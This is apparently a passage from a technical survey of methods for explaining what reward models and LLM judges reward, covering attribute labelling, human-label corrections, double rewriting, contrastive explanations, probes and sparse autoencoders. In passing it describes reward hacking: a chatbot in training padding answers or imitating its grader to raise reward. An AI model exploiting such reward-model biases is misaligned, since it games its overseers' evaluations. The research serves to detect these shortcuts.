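Vague wording leaves more for the labeller to decide. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked 10 models to judge whether answers were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, though the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. A stricter labeller can make as many mistakes as a lenient one if it rejects more good answers while accepting fewer bad ones. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss a large change in how often the labeller marks an attribute as present.

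Longer definitions may not be enough to make a judge apply a criterion as written. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that judges frequently follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics, a simple classifier predicted the judge's output better than chance from the criterion's text alone. This could be partly because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and the study doesn't claim to show a cause.

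Clifford and colleagues tested directly whether different models interpret the same principle in the same way. They took 10 principles proposed by each of six models and had all six models apply all 60 to the same pairs of responses. For each principle and pair, a model labelled whether the principle applied and, if so, which response the principle favoured.

| | Two different models | One model repeated |
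|---|---|---|
| Agree on whether the principle applies | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Pick the same response when both say it applies | 72.2% | 80.5% |

Coin flips would agree on the response 50% of the time. A single model's disagreement with itself is large enough to account for most of the disagreement between models, but about 8 percentage points seem to come from models reading the words differently. Some of that comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, without which agreement between models averages about 75%. Rewriting the principles to be less ambiguous barely helped. Agreement on the response rose to 73.0%, but agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%.

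An explanation in words is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the model that labelled the attributes and the prompt it was given. "This reward model favours clearer responses" means that it favours responses that a particular model, given a particular prompt, labels as clearer, and a reader may understand "clearer" differently. To let others check the claim, a developer can publish the labelling prompt, a few labelled pairs and the rate at which a second model agrees on each attribute. The developer should also refit the regression with the second model's labels, as Sharma and colleagues did in the sycophancy study. If an attribute's weight disappears, the attribute as worded doesn't describe what the evaluator rewards, even if the first model's labels predict the evaluator's verdicts well.

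### When one model does several jobs

The problem is harder to notice when the same model proposes the attributes, labels the responses and is the judge under study. Suppose the model mistakes confident writing for accurate writing. It prefers confident responses when judging, proposes "is more accurate" as the attribute that explains those preferences, and then labels the confident responses as more accurate. Because all three steps share the same mistake, the label predicts the verdict almost perfectly, and the developer wrongly concludes that the judge rewards accuracy.

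Different models can make the same mistakes. A reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements may have learned GPT-4's errors, and a labeller from the same family is likely to repeat them. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a related problem in search systems, where one model may both rank documents and grade the system's output. The system may then get a high grade only because it has learned to imitate the grader.

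Movva and colleagues reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. The two models that name their features and check the names are closely related, so both could misinterpret a word in the same way, but neither can change the feature values that the names have to match. Movva and colleagues also asked a language model whether annotators' written reasons matched any of the four features active in a pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, and for 33.3% when they substituted four inactive features, so its threshold for a match was low. The difference between the two figures is better evidence than the 60.4% alone.

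A developer studying an AI judge seems to lose little by using attribute labels from a source other than that judge. Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's verdicts with 82.2% accuracy from its own labels and 82.0% from the majority label of all 19 judges. This removes one reason for letting a judge label the responses used to explain its verdicts, though the majority labels may still be wrong, since all the judges may share a mistake.

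### Better labels and what they cost

The model that labels attributes doesn't need to see which response won, though the model that proposes them usually does, so the verdict can be hidden from the labeller. Leaving out the name of the model that wrote each response also helps. Where a short program can do the labelling, it is cheaper than a language model, and its labels can't be biased by a judgement of the response's quality.

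Asking about each attribute in a separate call limits the halo effect. When Sunkavalli did this with six of the cheaper judges, the median correlation left between skills fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But labelling 4,000 pairs on 20 attributes in both orders this way takes 160,000 calls, and a second labeller doubles that. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework that uses a separate call for each criterion, offsets some of the cost by caching the part of the prompt that stays the same.

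Labelling in both orders lets the developer discard any label that depends on position. Cao and colleagues show how much this changes:

| | One order | Both orders, stable labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when two judges chose the same winner | 78.5% | 91.9% |
| Agreement when they chose different winners | 69.5% | 85.9% |
| Labels usable for both judges, same winner | 52.9% | 30.4% |
| Labels usable for both judges, different winners | 48.0% | 22.0% |

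The remaining labels are more reliable, but they come from the clearer cases, and an attribute's effect may differ in the others. The finding that judges mostly agree about attributes even when they disagree about winners also depends on the filter. With labels from one order only, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5% and 76.7%), so the finding applies to differences clear enough that the label stays the same when the order is swapped. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the order effect and removes it statistically, then calibrates several judges against a limited number of human comparisons.

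Using several labellers helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Three models from one company therefore provide less of a check than three from different companies. A majority vote among models from different families reduces random mistakes and the effect of each family's own biases, but it does not remove biases that all the families share.

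### Correcting the estimates with human labels

To find a bias that all the models share, the developer needs labels from people, who should not see the verdicts either. A few of these labels can reveal a constant bias. Sunkavalli used essays with human scores to adjust each judge's average, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays and to 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays. The developer also has to repeat the adjustment when the model changes, since one new version of Claude Sonnet scored the same essays 133 points lower than the previous version.

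The developer can go further and use human labels to correct the estimated effect itself. The simplest form of a method called prediction-powered inference starts with the model's labels on every pair, then adds the average difference between human and model labels on a random subset. Suppose that the model's labels on 4,000 pairs give an attribute a win rate of 60%. People label 200 of these pairs and get 51%, while the model's labels on the same 200 give 61%. The corrected estimate is

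$$60\% + (51\% - 61\%) = 50\%$$

The false effect is gone, and the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the 200 human labels alone. People would have to label nearly 500 pairs to match that margin without the model.

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regressions and to subsets in which some pairs were more likely to be chosen than others. It replaces each model label d̂ with a corrected one:

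$$\tilde d = \hat d + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(d - \hat d)$$

Here d is the human label, π is the probability that a pair is chosen for human labelling, and R is 1 if the pair was chosen and 0 if not. Suppose the model gives +1 to 20 similar pairs whose correct label is −1, and people check one of them, so π is 0.05. That pair's corrected label is 1 − 2/0.05, or −39. The other 19 stay at +1, so the average of the 20 is −1, which is correct. The method works even if the model's labels are badly biased, provided that the human labels are right, the developer knows π, and every pair has some chance of being chosen. But a few values as extreme as −39 make the estimate noisy.

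Baumann and colleagues measured how often this noise leads to wrong conclusions. Without a correction, false effects appeared in 30 to 38% of tests where there was no real effect, even when human labels replaced some of the model's. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was about 10%. A related method, confidence-driven inference, sends people the texts that the model has probably mislabelled and adjusts how much weight the model's labels get. It reduced the rate of false effects to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected methods missed or reversed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model, though about 20% of the conclusions were still wrong.

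A correction is worthwhile only if the labelling model is accurate enough. In the simple win-rate example, if the model's mistakes fall evenly on both sides, its labels stop narrowing the margin of error once it mislabels about a quarter of pairs. A developer can estimate that error rate for each attribute from the first hundred or so human labels, before paying for the rest. The model's labels may well be worth keeping for "uses more humour", but for "is more factually accurate" the money may be better spent on people who can check the facts.

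## Testing an attribute by rewriting responses

Better labels make an estimate more accurate, but it still measures a correlation and controls only for the attributes on the developer's list. Rewriting doesn't require a complete list, because the developer changes one attribute of a response, tries to keep everything else the same and checks whether the score changes.

### Why average scores mislead

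The simplest way to measure how a list affects a reward model's score is to average the scores of all responses that contain one and subtract the average for those that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain in *RATE* why this goes wrong. Suppose that the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will give the negative reviews lower scores, so it will appear to prefer positive reviews. Collecting more reviews from the same source doesn't help, because the negative ones will still contain more typos. The averages also mix scores from different prompts, which can't be compared.

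What the developer wants to know is how much the score would change, on average, if a response gained the attribute and nothing else about it changed. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect, or ATE. The "treatment" here is the attribute:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\,\big]$$

In this formula, y(1) and y(0) are the same response with and without the attribute. The dataset contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other. Wang and colleagues search for biases using R(A), which estimates this kind of effect from rewritten responses.

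Adding an attribute and removing it can have effects of different sizes. Suppose that 300 responses have a list and 700 don't. Removing the lists lowers the score by 0.2 points on average, while adding a list to the others raises it by 1.0. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76. Reber and colleagues recommend choosing the figure that fits the question. For a developer who fears that a chatbot will learn to put lists everywhere, the relevant figure is 1.0, the average increase in score from adding a list.

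### Rewriting twice

A language model can write the missing version, but it often changes more than the instruction asks for. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as their rewriter and found that it nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute they had asked it to change. Their solution is to rewrite every response twice:

1. The rewriter flips the attribute, with an instruction to change nothing else.
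2. The rewriter takes the new version and flips the attribute back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites. The developer subtracts the score of the rewrite without the attribute from the score of the one with it, and leaves the original out of the comparison.
4. The developer averages these differences over all the responses.

One of their tests shows why the second rewrite matters. They took film reviews and asked whether a reward model cares if a review starts with a vowel, which it presumably doesn't. They then added typos, but only to the reviews that did start with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". Its three versions scored as follows:

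| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The typos caused the whole two-point difference, and they don't affect the second comparison because neither rewrite has any.

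The original response is still useful for checking the rewriter. It has the same attribute as the second rewrite, so any difference between their scores comes from side effects of rewriting. Here that difference is 2.0 points. Side effects also occur in data without planted typos. When Reber and colleagues rewrote HH-RLHF responses twice for sentiment, the scores from the reward model ArmoRM did not return to their original distribution.

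### When the side effects don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It may fix typos always or only sometimes, but it must be as likely to fix them when adding the attribute as when removing it. The other is that side effects add to the score without interacting with the attribute. The score then has two separate parts:

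$$r = f(\text{attribute, fixed features}) + g(\text{side effects})$$

The two g terms have the same average, so they cancel when we subtract one rewrite's score from the other's, leaving only the effect of the attribute.

Length can easily break the assumption about direction. Suppose that the rewriter lengthens answers by adding a useful fact and shortens them by cutting one. If the extra words raise the score by 0.1 points and the fact raises it by 0.6, double rewriting gives an estimate of 0.7 for length. The second rewrite can't correct this error, because the error changes direction along with the length.

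The other assumption would fail if, for example, a reward model added one point for a list, but only in text without typos. Adding a list to a response full of typos would then gain nothing, but double rewriting compares two clean versions and so gives an effect of one point. That figure is wrong for the responses in the dataset, although it may be right for a chatbot that rarely makes typos.

The proof shows only that the method works when both assumptions hold. Reber and colleagues don't claim that real rewriters and reward models always satisfy them, so they also tested the method on cases where they had good reason to expect a particular answer.

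### Tests with a known answer

In the vowel test, the share of misspelt words was raised step by step. As it rose, the comparison of average scores and the single-rewrite estimate both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is, so length should hardly affect the score. The film reviews were selected so that length and positive sentiment were unrelated at first and then increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation grew, the difference in average score between long and short reviews rose sharply. The estimate from a single rewrite was near zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero throughout.

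They also measured how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness, which should have a real effect, in a dataset where they gradually made the helpful answers more complex. The true effect should be positive and stay the same whatever the mix of answers. Both rewriting methods gave fairly constant estimates, with the double rewrite the steadier, but the difference in averages kept growing.

These results are good evidence that double rewriting removes a correlation present in the data, but weaker evidence about side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typos are an easy case because GPT-4o corrects them in both directions.

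### How much of length bias is due to length

Reber and colleagues then measured several leading reward models on ordinary datasets. The difference in average scores showed much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller effects of sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may result mainly from how researchers measured it.

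One of their examples shows how this can happen. A hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o made it longer but also tidied the layout and capitalization, and the score rose to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the tidy layout remained and the score fell only to 0.163. The estimated gain from length is therefore 0.040 with a single rewrite and 0.010 with the double rewrite.

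The finding also affects claims that a bias has been removed from a reward model. OffsetBias was meant to correct several biases of an earlier reward model, FsfairX, including its length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, OffsetBias reduced the length bias less than the simple comparison suggests, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

Researchers still report length bias as a correlation. *One Bias After Another*, for example, gives a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and reward for one model on RewardBench 2. That correlation may help predict which responses will score highly, but it doesn't show how the reward would change if a chatbot padded its answers.

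The double-rewrite result is also ambiguous, because it depends on how GPT-4o lengthens an answer when asked to. If GPT-4o adds mostly filler, a small effect shows that filler raises the reward only slightly, and the reward model may still favour answers that are longer because they are thorough. A chatbot in training could also find a way to write long answers that raises the reward more than GPT-4o's did.

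To save money, Wang and colleagues calculate R(A) from single rewrites, using the original response as the version without the attribute. A rewriter that generally improved the text would therefore raise R(A) for every attribute. They reduce this risk by telling the rewriter not to correct mistakes. They also require that a judge usually prefer the version without the attribute, which probably helps too, since a general improvement should make the judge more likely to prefer the rewrite.

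### Explaining a single verdict

Jiang and colleagues explain why one particular response beat another, which an average effect doesn't show. They make small changes to the two responses and check whether the winner changes. They call the results contrastive explanations. A change that reverses the verdict is a "counterfactual", and one that doesn't is a "semifactual".

The method uses 15 attributes: avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words in a response. It then rewrites the response around those words, making the winning response worse or the losing response better. This gives 15 new versions of each response. The reward model compares each version with the other original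 response.

In one example, a user asks about a phone number. The winning response avoids giving out private information, while the losing one tries to find details about the number's owner. Two reward models, v1 and v2, with the same design but different training data, both pick the winning response. v1's verdict flipped when GPT-4o made that response worse in appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness or informativeness. v2's verdict flipped only for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2 was responding to the privacy problem, while v1 was responding more to the manner of the reply and how informative it was. The original scores could not have shown this difference, since both models had picked the same response.

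Counting flips over many comparisons shows which attributes generally affect a reward model's verdicts. On a dataset about harmful requests, v2's verdict flipped most often when the winning response became more harmful, answered a question it had avoided, or became less sensitive or neutral. This fits v2's training, since it was the only one of the study's three reward models trained on that dataset.

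The method can also suggest faults worth testing on a larger sample. v2 gave a reply about betting on dog fights a higher score after GPT-4o made it less polite. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 similar cases in which a rewrite had inserted "the hell" into a question such as "What do you mean?". The three smaller reward models scored the rude version higher in 51 to 75% of cases. Two larger models did so in 30% and 15% of cases.

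Whether an edit flips the verdict depends on the gap between the two original scores as well as on the attribute. In the kettle example, response A scored 2.1 and response B scored 0.9, so an edit that lowered A's score by half a point would leave the verdict unchanged. If B had scored 1.9, the same edit would have reversed it. The size of the score change is therefore worth reporting alongside flips. The result also depends on which response the rewriter changes. The attributes that most often flipped a verdict by making the winner worse were only weakly related to those that did so by making the loser better.

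Another problem is that the prompt asks GPT-4o to make the response worse or better on the attribute, and also worse or better than the other response overall. The second request helps produce flips. The method found a flip in both directions for 80% of comparisons on a helpfulness dataset, compared with 21% when GPT-4o was asked for random changes. But it can also lead GPT-4o to change whatever will reverse the verdict, including things the attribute doesn't cover. A flip under "clarity" shows that the reward model responded to the edit, but a reader still has to check whether the edit changed only clarity.

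### Flips that any edit could cause

Some verdicts are so close that almost any edit would reverse them, which can make an attribute seem to matter when it doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. When they changed the patient's gender, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

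One recommended check is to compare each edit with a placebo, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about the same share of the text. When this check was applied to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same check still detected a small but clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

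A developer can use the same control on a reward model. If turning a list into prose reverses 15% of verdicts, and rewording the list's items reverses 14%, the list format explains very little of the effect. Comparing changes in score is better still, because a flip rate ignores changes too small to reverse a verdict. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on a model's probabilities were much better than flip rates at detecting effects.

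With an AI judge, changes in the wrong direction give a rough idea of the noise. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a language model wrote one response that met a criterion and one that violated it, and a judge marked each separately. Across 493 pairs, the verdicts differed in the expected direction in 37.7%, differed in the opposite direction in 17.8%, and were the same in 44.4%. Reporting only the 37.7% would make the judge seem more responsive to the criterion than it was. The model that wrote the responses may have caused some of the failures, although the researchers had inspected the pairs by hand.

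### Training a model to explain verdicts

Contrastive explanations need new rewrites for every verdict and are limited to a fixed list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* (September 2026) uses the results of rewriting tests to train a language model, the explainer, to suggest attributes without rewriting. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer writes a few short descriptions of why one may have scored higher, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

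The training has four steps:

1. **Learn the format.** GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. **Propose.** For each of 4,000 other pairs, the explainer writes four sets of attributes, with enough randomness to make them differ. A program removes duplicates.
3. **Test.** A rewriter adds each attribute to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reward model then scores the new versions.
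4. **Learn from the results.** The researchers pair the attributes that passed both tests with an equal number that didn't. A standard method called direct preference optimisation then makes the explainer more likely to write attributes like those that passed.

If y^L is the lower-scoring response and y^H the higher-scoring one, an attribute m passes both tests when

$$r(x, y^L_{+m}) - r(x, y^L) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r(x, y^H_{-m}) - r(x, y^H) < 0$$

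For a question about which animals are predators, the explainer suggested that one reward model had rewarded bullet points or labels. Adding them to the losing response raised its score by 1.2 points, and removing them from the winner lowered its score by 0.8. In another example, both responses gave the wrong answer to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where v is −1, so something other than correctness must have decided the verdict. The winner, which gave 24, lost 3.6 points when the rewriter removed its step-by-step working, and the loser gained 1.3 points when the rewriter added some.

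The researchers evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three attributes for each. They compared it with GPT-4o, and with a version of contrastive explanations in which GPT-4o picked three attributes from the fixed list. The table shows how many attributes passed both tests, using the best version of the explainer for each reward model:

| Reward model | *RewardExplainer* | GPT-4o | Contrastive explanations |
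|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 48% | 36% | 21% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 45% | 38% | 19% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 41% | 35% | 23% |

The explainer improved by learning from the test results. On FsfairX, only 32% of its attributes passed before this training, slightly below GPT-4o's pass rate. When the researchers repeated the training three times for one reward model, the pass rate varied by less than two percentage points.

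Even so, about half of the explanations fail at least one test. On FsfairX, 48% of the attributes passed both tests, 17% passed only when the rewriter added the attribute, 10% passed only when it removed the attribute, and 25% passed neither. A developer can't tell which group an explanation belongs to without running the tests.

An attribute passes a test if the score changes in the expected direction, however slightly. If scores moved at random after an edit, about half of the attributes would pass each test and a quarter would pass both, so some of the 48% may have passed by luck. Some failures may also have little to do with the reward model. For the contrastive explanations, only 27% passed when the rewriter added the attribute, far fewer than the half expected by chance, probably because the failures include attributes that didn't distinguish the two responses or that the rewriter couldn't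 edit. Broad attributes such as "clarity" are especially likely to fail for these reasons.

Developers need the rewriting tests because an attribute can reliably predict which response scores higher without the score changing as expected when someone adds or removes that attribute. In another test, the researchers gave a language model one attribute and the two responses, and asked which response fitted the attribute better. For the best explainer on FsfairX, the model picked the higher-scoring response 92% of the time.

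Training on rewriting tests also carries a risk, because the explainer learns to write whatever passes, and an attribute may pass because of other changes the rewriter makes. In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the attribute was answering directly before giving context. The losing response was muddled and said that cattle have wings. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which made the response more correct as well as more direct, and the score rose by 2.7 points. Moving the direct statement later in the winning response lowered its score by only 1.3 points. The researchers used different models to rewrite responses for training and for evaluation, but both came from OpenAI and may rewrite in similar ways.

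The explainer's suggestions can also reveal a reward model's general tendencies. The researchers grouped its suggestions for RM-Mistral-7B, drawn from 100 pairs, into 15 tendencies, including preferences for visible structure, a friendly manner and sometimes a statement of confidence at the end. They later used the explainer's suggestions to find shortcuts and retrain the reward models.

### Getting usable rewrites

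The rewriter should change as little as possible, and its instructions must say so. Wang and colleagues tell it to keep the length, style and tone, and to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the attribute requires a change. For tests of formatting, they add that the facts and all other formatting must also stay the same. *RewardExplainer* has a model first mark the short phrases that show the attribute, and the rewriter then uses these phrases to guide its edits. Marking helped most when removing attributes. On a 10-point scale for how clean an edit was, one judge gave removals an average of 9.3 with marking and 8.0 without it.

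Reading a sample of rewrites will catch mistakes that no one would think to forbid. Reber and colleagues found that when a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it. When asked to make the tone of a reply more positive, GPT-4o explained what "task rabbit" was, though the reply had only asked what the term meant. The second rewrite kept the explanation, so the comparison no longer tested replies that ask for clarification. Reber and colleagues then added an instruction not to answer questions.

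Using several rewriters gives better evidence than using one, because it protects against the habits of a single model. Wang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for their final tests, and found that the score changes from different rewriters were clearly correlated. But all three models may tidy up text in the same way. Double rewriting can remove the effect of a shared habit, provided that the habit is the same whether the model is adding or removing the attribute. Using both methods multiplies the number of rewrites, but they can be cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

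A developer should also check that each rewrite changed the intended attribute. Wang and colleagues used a model to check for the attribute before and after rewriting. For 16 of their 17 attributes, more than 90% of the rewrites had the attribute. The exception was long bullets with several sentences, which appeared in 30% of the originals and only 77% of the rewrites. Because the rewriter changed this attribute in only about half the pairs, the measured effect probably understates the real one.

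To look for side effects, they gave another model the original and the rewrite and asked it to guess the attribute. The guess was essentially right in the vast majority of cases, which shows that the attribute was the most noticeable difference between the two versions. Smaller differences could still affect the score.

Language models can miss such differences. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the meaning was still the same. When a rewriter had also reworded the rest of the passage, the models wrongly approved the new version 23 to 60 percentage points more often than when only the claim had changed. One model's answer mentioned the shift from "often" to "always" but still approved the passage. Giving the models a checklist of changes to look for,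 such as changes in certainty, frequency and scope, reduced these wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. A closer review of 24 of the rewrites found possible changes beyond the deliberate one in 20 of them.

Small edits seem to be much safer. In *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, a human reviewer checked 100 minimal edits that a model had already approved. The edits removed the intended feature in 98 cases and left the text's correct label unchanged in 94. A developer can measure the same two rates for a new rewriter with a few hours of human checking.

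### Attributes that can't be changed alone

Some attributes have no clear opposite. When Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". So they used only datasets in which every response clearly has the attribute or lacks it.

Changing other attributes always changes something else too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes perfect counterfactual versions of a text as intractable and treats model-written ones as approximations. Correcting a wrong answer may mean changing the reasoning that led to it. Making a response "more helpful" may involve better facts, more detail and a warmer tone, so the measured effect is the combined effect of all these changes.

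Detail is hard to test separately from length because adding detail nearly always adds words. Words can be added without detail, though, so a padded response can serve as a control. Suppose the short answer about the kettle scores 0.9, a version with 20 words of padding scores 1.0, and a version with 20 words of useful detail scores 1.9. Length alone then adds about 0.1 points, and the detail adds the other 0.9.

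## Looking inside the reward model and reading a judge's stated reasons

Detail and length are hard to separate by rewriting, but a reward model may represent them separately in its internal numbers. A developer who has the model's files can inspect those numbers, change them and recalculate the score. A developer can't do this with an AI judge that runs on another company's servers, but the judge can still write out its reasons, which are less reliable evidence.

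### Which words raise the score

Token attribution divides a response's score among its tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The fastest method uses gradients, which measure how much the score changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. LIME deletes random sets of words, scores each shortened version and fits a regression that predicts the score from the words that remain. SHAP adds the words in many orders and averages the change in score that each word causes.

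Suppose a reward model gives an empty response 0 points, "not" −0.2, "bad" −1.0 and "not bad" 0.6. Adding "not" to the empty response lowers the score by 0.2, and adding it to "bad" raises the score by 1.6, so SHAP gives "not" the average of these changes, 0.7. The same calculation gives "bad" −0.1. The two values add up to 0.6, the score of the whole phrase, but that score comes from the mild approval the words express together, which neither expresses alone.

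Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, applied both methods to a pair of responses from HH-RLHF. The user says they feel much better when drunk. In the preferred response, the assistant suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead, while in the rejected one it is "glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake".

| Response | Word | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | alcohol | +0.72 | +0.078 |
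| Preferred | mindfulness | +0.29 | +0.072 |
| Rejected | alcohol | +0.14 | +0.005 |
| Rejected | drink | −0.14 | +0.003 |

"Alcohol" has the largest SHAP value in the preferred response, but its value is only about a fifth as large in the other response, so the result doesn't show that the model rewards mentions of alcohol. Oprea and Bâra conclude that supportive framing matters more than keywords. This interpretation is sensible, but they supplied it themselves, since neither method produces a phrase such as "suggests another way to cope with stress". The methods also give opposite results on whether "drink" raised or lowered the score.

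Highlighted words are easy to overinterpret. In another pair, both responses propose a cruel prank on a schoolmate, and Oprea and Bâra suggest that the model preferred the first because its harm was less explicit. The LIME weights alone don't support this explanation, since the most negative weight in either response belongs to "gullible", a word in the preferred response.

Some attributes, such as a missing safety warning or steps in the wrong order, have no word to highlight. Deleting words also creates broken text unlike what the reward model normally scores. Token attribution can suggest where to look, but someone still has to turn the highlighted words into an attribute and test it by rewriting responses.

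### Probing for an attribute

Researchers use a linear probe to look for a known attribute in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to a score. A reward model's final layer represents the prompt and response as a list of activations, h, often several thousand long. The reward head, the small output layer that replaced the word predictor, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the score is w · h, plus a constant in some models.

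To build a probe for lists, a developer averages the activations of responses with lists, subtracts the average for responses without lists, and scales the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p. The score changes by w · p points for each unit of movement in that direction.

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (4, 5) for responses with lists and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). Two reward heads could receive these same activations and treat them differently:

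| Reward head, w | Points per unit, w · p | Average score with lists | Average score without lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probe detects lists equally well in both cases, but only the first head uses the information. A reward model is likely to contain information that it doesn't use for scoring, because it starts as a language model that learned to predict all kinds of text. Its activations may well indicate which language a response is in or whether it is a poem, even if neither affects the score. A probe's ability to detect an attribute is therefore not enough to show that the model rewards it.

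The one-point gap in the first row is also the difference in average scores, so it has all the problems of that measure. If the responses with lists are more detailed, p will partly be a direction for detail. *One Bias After Another* avoids much of this problem by building its probes from matched texts. Its uncertainty probe uses each answer twice, once as a plain statement and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

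To test whether the score depends on a direction, the developer removes it from the activations:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

At the final layer, removing the direction p lowers the score by exactly (p · h)(w · p), so no response's score changes if w · p is zero. Removal is more informative at earlier layers, because the rest of the model processes the activations further and no simple product predicts the result. A developer can remove the direction there, run the rest of the model and see whether the score changes.

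*One Bias After Another* removed directions at the final layer of five reward models. All five had scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Removing the corresponding direction weakened this preference, so that direction had affected the scores. An older model favoured wordy answers to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced both biases.

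Sycophancy was harder to isolate. On questions that each model could answer correctly, adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer led the models to favour that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce these errors without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The models respond to agreement, but no single direction represented only unjustified agreement.

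A direction can also carry different information in different models. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the rating that scored highest correlated with the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the directions apparently contained useful information about which answers were right. A developer who removes a direction should therefore check what else changes.

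### Autoencoders trained on a reward model

A probe needs labels for an attribute chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder can find recurring features in a reward model's activations without such labels, just as it finds recurring differences between responses in their embeddings. These features describe what that reward model represents, which may include things a general embedding misses.

In an early experiment in 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with 7 billion parameters, with about 32,000 features per layer. They searched the 2,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the largest score gaps. They used gradients to quickly estimate each feature's effect and chose 300 features based on those estimates. They then set each of these features to zero and recalculated the scores.

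The features that affected the score were often superficial. One was active on "I don't know", and setting it to zero raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the scores of responses with web addresses or repeated text. The researchers then wrote new responses to test their interpretations. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Setting the matching features to zero usually removed only part of the gain.

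The rest may come from other features or from side effects of the edits. For example, an edit that shortens a response might also remove its final full stop, which this model rewarded. Comparing the active features before and after an edit can help catch such changes. The search could also miss an attribute that makes a small difference to many pairs, because it might not appear among the 2,000 most extreme pairs.

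### A reward model built from features

If the reward head works directly on the features, each feature's contribution to the score is known exactly. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a model, called SARM. They first trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the activations at the end of each text. They then discarded the later layers and attached a reward head to the features:

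$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here z_i is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features, and w_i is its weight. They kept the autoencoder fixed while they trained the weights and the earlier layers on ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o then named the features after reading texts in which they were active.

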